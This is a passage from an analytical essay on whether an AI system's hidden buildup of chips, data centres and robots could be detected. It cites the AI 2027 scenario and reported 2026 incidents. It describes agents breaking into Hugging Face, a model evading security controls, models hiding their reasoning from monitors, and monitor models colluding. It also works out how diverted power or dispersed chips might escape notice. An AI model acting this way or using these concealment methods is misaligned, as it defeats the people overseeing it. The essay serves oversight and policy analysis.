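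Doubling every year means growing by about 6 per cent a month, close to the slow growth that monthly reports missed in the earlier example. Faster growth would be easier to notice but would leave less time to act. Suppose a robot economy becomes too large to stop once it reaches 10 per cent of the human economy, and a government needs one year to pass and enforce a law against it.

| Doubling time | Growth per month | Time to grow from 0.1% to 10% | Size when the government must start |
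|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 6.6 years | 5% |
| 6 months | 12% | 3.3 years | 2.5% |
| 3 months | 26% | 20 months | 0.6% |
| 8 weeks | 46% | 1 year | 0.1% |

With yearly doubling, the growth could pass for an ordinary boom, but observers would have more than six years to become suspicious. With doubling every eight weeks, nobody would mistake the growth for an ordinary boom, but the government would have to begin legislating almost as soon as the zones opened. Cover would matter most in the middle rows, where a government might lose the few months it had by arguing over whether the growth was just unusually good business.

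The scenario's numbers show how hard it is to build up quickly and still look ordinary. Its factories make a million robots a month at the end of 2028, and the AI kills nearly everyone in the middle of 2030. If output doubled once a year, the factories would make about 32 million robots by then, fewer than one for every hundred workers in the world. To make one for every worker, they would have to double output every seven or eight weeks. The AI might need far fewer robots, since a robot can work all night and many human jobs serve only other humans. Still, the timetable seems to require output to grow much faster than doubling every year.

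In the scenario, habituation matters mainly in 2028 and 2029, while officials could still have refused the buildup. By 2030 the AI has captured governments and the media and easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live, so habituation is no longer needed to explain why people allow it.

### What outsiders could see

Satellite photographs can show a large data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines during construction, and its electricity use gives a rough idea of how many machines are running. Neither shows what the machines are computing. Suppose a site draws 500 megawatts and AI systems divert 2 per cent of that to a project nobody approved. The diverted 10 megawatts would run about 6,700 chips, if each needed 1.5 kilowatts including its cooling. Outside observers could not distinguish the diversion from ordinary variation in the site's demand. The owner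 might find it by comparing what each chip was doing with the jobs staff had authorized.

AI Frontiers doubts that chips and data centres reveal much even about a rival's progress. Washington might see China stockpile advanced chips and conclude that China was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or Washington might miss an efficient new model design that needed few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Spies would also have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories are working on the most advanced models, some at several sites. A breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it.

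*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argues that the plan lacks clear limits whose crossing a rival could detect. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that AI development is much less visible than nuclear weapons were. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to these critics and restate their argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Even if they are right about what governments would want to do, their argument does not help governments identify which buildings to worry about.

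These objections are strongest when a government tries to judge how capable a rival's AI is. They apply less to factories and robots, which must be built before anyone can use them. An observer who cannot tell what a data centre is computing can still count the lorries leaving a robot factory, although he may not know who will command the robots.

Counting chips at the factory may work better than counting buildings. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, for the United States and China to jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides could audit. The article calls control of the supply easy, because few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them. With a complete count, auditors could also tell how many chips were missing. If manufacturers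 had sold ten million chips and auditors found 99 per cent of them, the remaining 100,000 would need about 150 megawatts at the earlier rate. A single site of that size would be conspicuous, but the same chips spread across a hundred small sites might go unnoticed.

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Congress may add a more limited measure, closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips sold abroad, to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026. The tracking would help to monitor foreign buyers but would reveal little about an unapproved buildup inside an American company.

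### Where the comparison with exercises holds and where it fails

A data centre that serves customers and one that serves an AI system's hidden purpose need the same land, power and machines. Building one is therefore weak evidence of danger, like tanks near a border where a country holds exercises every autumn. Reacting is disruptive in both cases. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models for a time in September 2026 and said that this hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. A company that stops work over a false alarm may hesitate the next time, as may a government that mobilizes needlessly.

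A military exercise has an end date, and troops who stay beyond it give their neighbours reason for alarm, as Russian troops in Belarus did in February 2022. A company's data centre expansion has no end date, so observers have no set point at which to become suspicious, and each new site permanently adds to what an AI system could use. But observers should also be less reassured than Israel was before October 1973, because Israel had seen many similar episodes end harmlessly, while they have seen only one expansion, which is unfinished.

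An army has one commander, whereas several competing companies own the world's AI capacity. AI Frontiers rightly treats the number of laboratories as a problem for outside observers, but having many laboratories also makes it harder for an AI system to gather resources unnoticed. A system inside one company would control only that company's share, and competitors, suppliers and electricity companies would have their own reasons to ask about unusual orders. In AI 2027, competition fails to protect anyone because the rival AI systems strike a bargain with each other. The scenario depends heavily on that assumption, since without it each system would have a motive to expose the other.

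The owners of an AI company can inspect it far more closely than Israel could inspect the Egyptian army, because they control its buildings, staff and computer logs. They can also admit outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal models and systems. Apollo will assess whether the models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. These evaluators should see much more than military observers do on a guided visit to an exercise, but the company, like the host country, decides whether to admit them. A clean report would also be weak evidence about a more capable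 model trained a few months later.

This advantage disappears if the owners leave inspection to AI systems. In AI 2027 the company uses older models to watch Agent-5, but two of them are obsolete, one is colluding with it, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. A milder form of this problem may already exist. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, citing an Axios investigation with more than twenty sources, reports that some unreleased models are increasingly able to hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them.

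Some of the preparation could also be digital, leaving nothing for satellites to photograph. In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI system designs a successor loyal to itself and holds back on research that might have exposed it, all before the first robot factory appears. This is concealment rather than cover, since cover gives an innocent explanation for activity that others can see. Exercise cover is a useful comparison only for the later, physical stage, and by then the system may be advising the officials who would have to recognize the danger.

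Ordinary business would not explain everything, even in that stage. In the scenario, most of the zones' new capacity goes into making more capacity, which also happens in young industries. But governments also exempt the zones from regulation and let weapons operate without human approval. These steps are better indicators of an AI-directed buildup, because a company expanding to serve its customers does not need them. They would not prove that an AI system was behind the buildup, because a government afraid of losing a race would have its own motive to take them.

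### Getting used to broken rules

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalization of deviance* for a process she found when studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. An organization breaks one of its own safety norms, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions people treat the breach as normal. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and every safe return made the damage easier to accept. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the idea to AI developers and emphasizes that the process can happen without anyone meaning harm.

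Normalization of deviance differs from an observer's habituation in that an organization gets used to its own conduct, but it rests on a similar mistake about harmless outcomes. A failure that hurts nobody shows that such failures do not always cause harm, but it also shows that a safeguard did not work. People who consider only the lack of harm will feel safer after each such failure.

In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison applied the idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that an AI system will read. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), which discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, Willison wondered whether anyone would care about the weakness before it caused economic damage that made headlines.

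A different kind of failure made headlines in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, left a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Vaughan's description closely fits a company that knows which checks it needs and operates without them.

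California's complaint says that OpenAI told the state's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the state's account, and the total may include trivial episodes. NPR reports that the number is higher than what OpenAI has disclosed and what outside researchers have found, so if it is right, nobody outside the company noticed some of the episodes. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems entered places they should not have. But each company may find its own failures easier to accept when the others have the same problem.

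The Standard's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, which carries a Reuters report, adds that AI companies often disclosed such episodes weeks or months late, and disclosed some only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI published new rules on 16 September under which it promises to disclose incidents even when it is unsure whether they matter.

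Some of the evidence points away from complacency about faults. HotNews.ro reports that in February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training for one model after researchers found unwanted behaviour. But a later internal review found problems in more than 10 per cent of the model's active training environments, including tasks with errors and chances to cheat. When problems are that common, staff can hardly treat each one as an emergency.

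Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to describing the agents as rogue. They argue that investigations that focus on a model's behaviour and neglect the environment in which it operated and the decisions of managers risk building the company's defence for it. Their warning fits Vaughan's account, in which ordinary decisions by well-meaning people produce the disaster. It is also a reason for caution about the idea of an AI-directed buildup, since managers who had waived the inspections would have a strong interest in blaming the AI.

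### How people reacted in 2026

The inquiries that followed the break-in at Hugging Face suggest that people had not become thoroughly habituated to AI systems misbehaving. In August a group of 15 American states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reported a Senate investigation by 10 September. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida also opened inquiries.

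OpenAI also acknowledged in September that its agents had interacted with several federal sites in unexpected ways, according to AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). An Australian inquiry questioned the company in October, and OpenAI conceded that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). On 16 November California became the first state to sue over the attacks. Two days later Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over signs that agents had entered bank networks, according to *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha. Soha also reports that large American banks moved in October to stop outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts.

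OpenAI's pause in September followed an incident in which an internal model evaded security controls and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, and had delayed the release of another. He described the later start as a precaution and said no security incident had prompted it.

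These reactions show that people still respond strongly when an agent breaks into somebody else's computers. They are much weaker evidence about whether people would respond to growth in computing capacity, because a new data centre usually has planning permission and opens publicly, without the clear date, victim and culprit of a break-in. Residents in many places do oppose data centres, mostly over noise, water and electricity bills. Their objections may slow construction, but they apply equally to an ordinary data centre and one that an AI system wanted for itself.

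Warnings can lose their effect too. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and the heads of other laboratories supported him. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that eleven weeks after the first appeal there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". When Amodei, OpenAI and others renewed their appeals on 30 November, much of what they said was already familiar to readers.

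They also had an innocent explanation for the warnings. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The charge is hard to refute because a company may sincerely fear its own product and also gain from rules that burden its competitors. An official can then treat a warning as lobbying without examining whether it is true, much as he can treat a troop movement as training when an exercise has been announced.

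In Vaughan's study, the people closest to the danger often failed to see it coming, but many of those at the AI laboratories seem to see it. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) had reported similar fears among researchers in September. The division resembles Israel's in October 1973, when some intelligence analysts expected war but the leaders who could order mobilization waited.

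A closer precedent may be the months before Russia's invasion in 2022, when governments could see the danger but could not agree to make the sacrifices a response required. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it to a competitor that kept working. Anthropic has also begun an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei has asked Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long.

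The Business Times reports that public concern and large Democratic gains in the November elections have made safety legislation more likely, and lawmakers are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Audits would be more like the cheap precautions in the earlier cost calculation than mobilization, since a company can keep operating while auditors examine its records. They would help against a disguised buildup only if the auditors also examined how the company used its chips, who had ordered new equipment, and whether a person could explain why.
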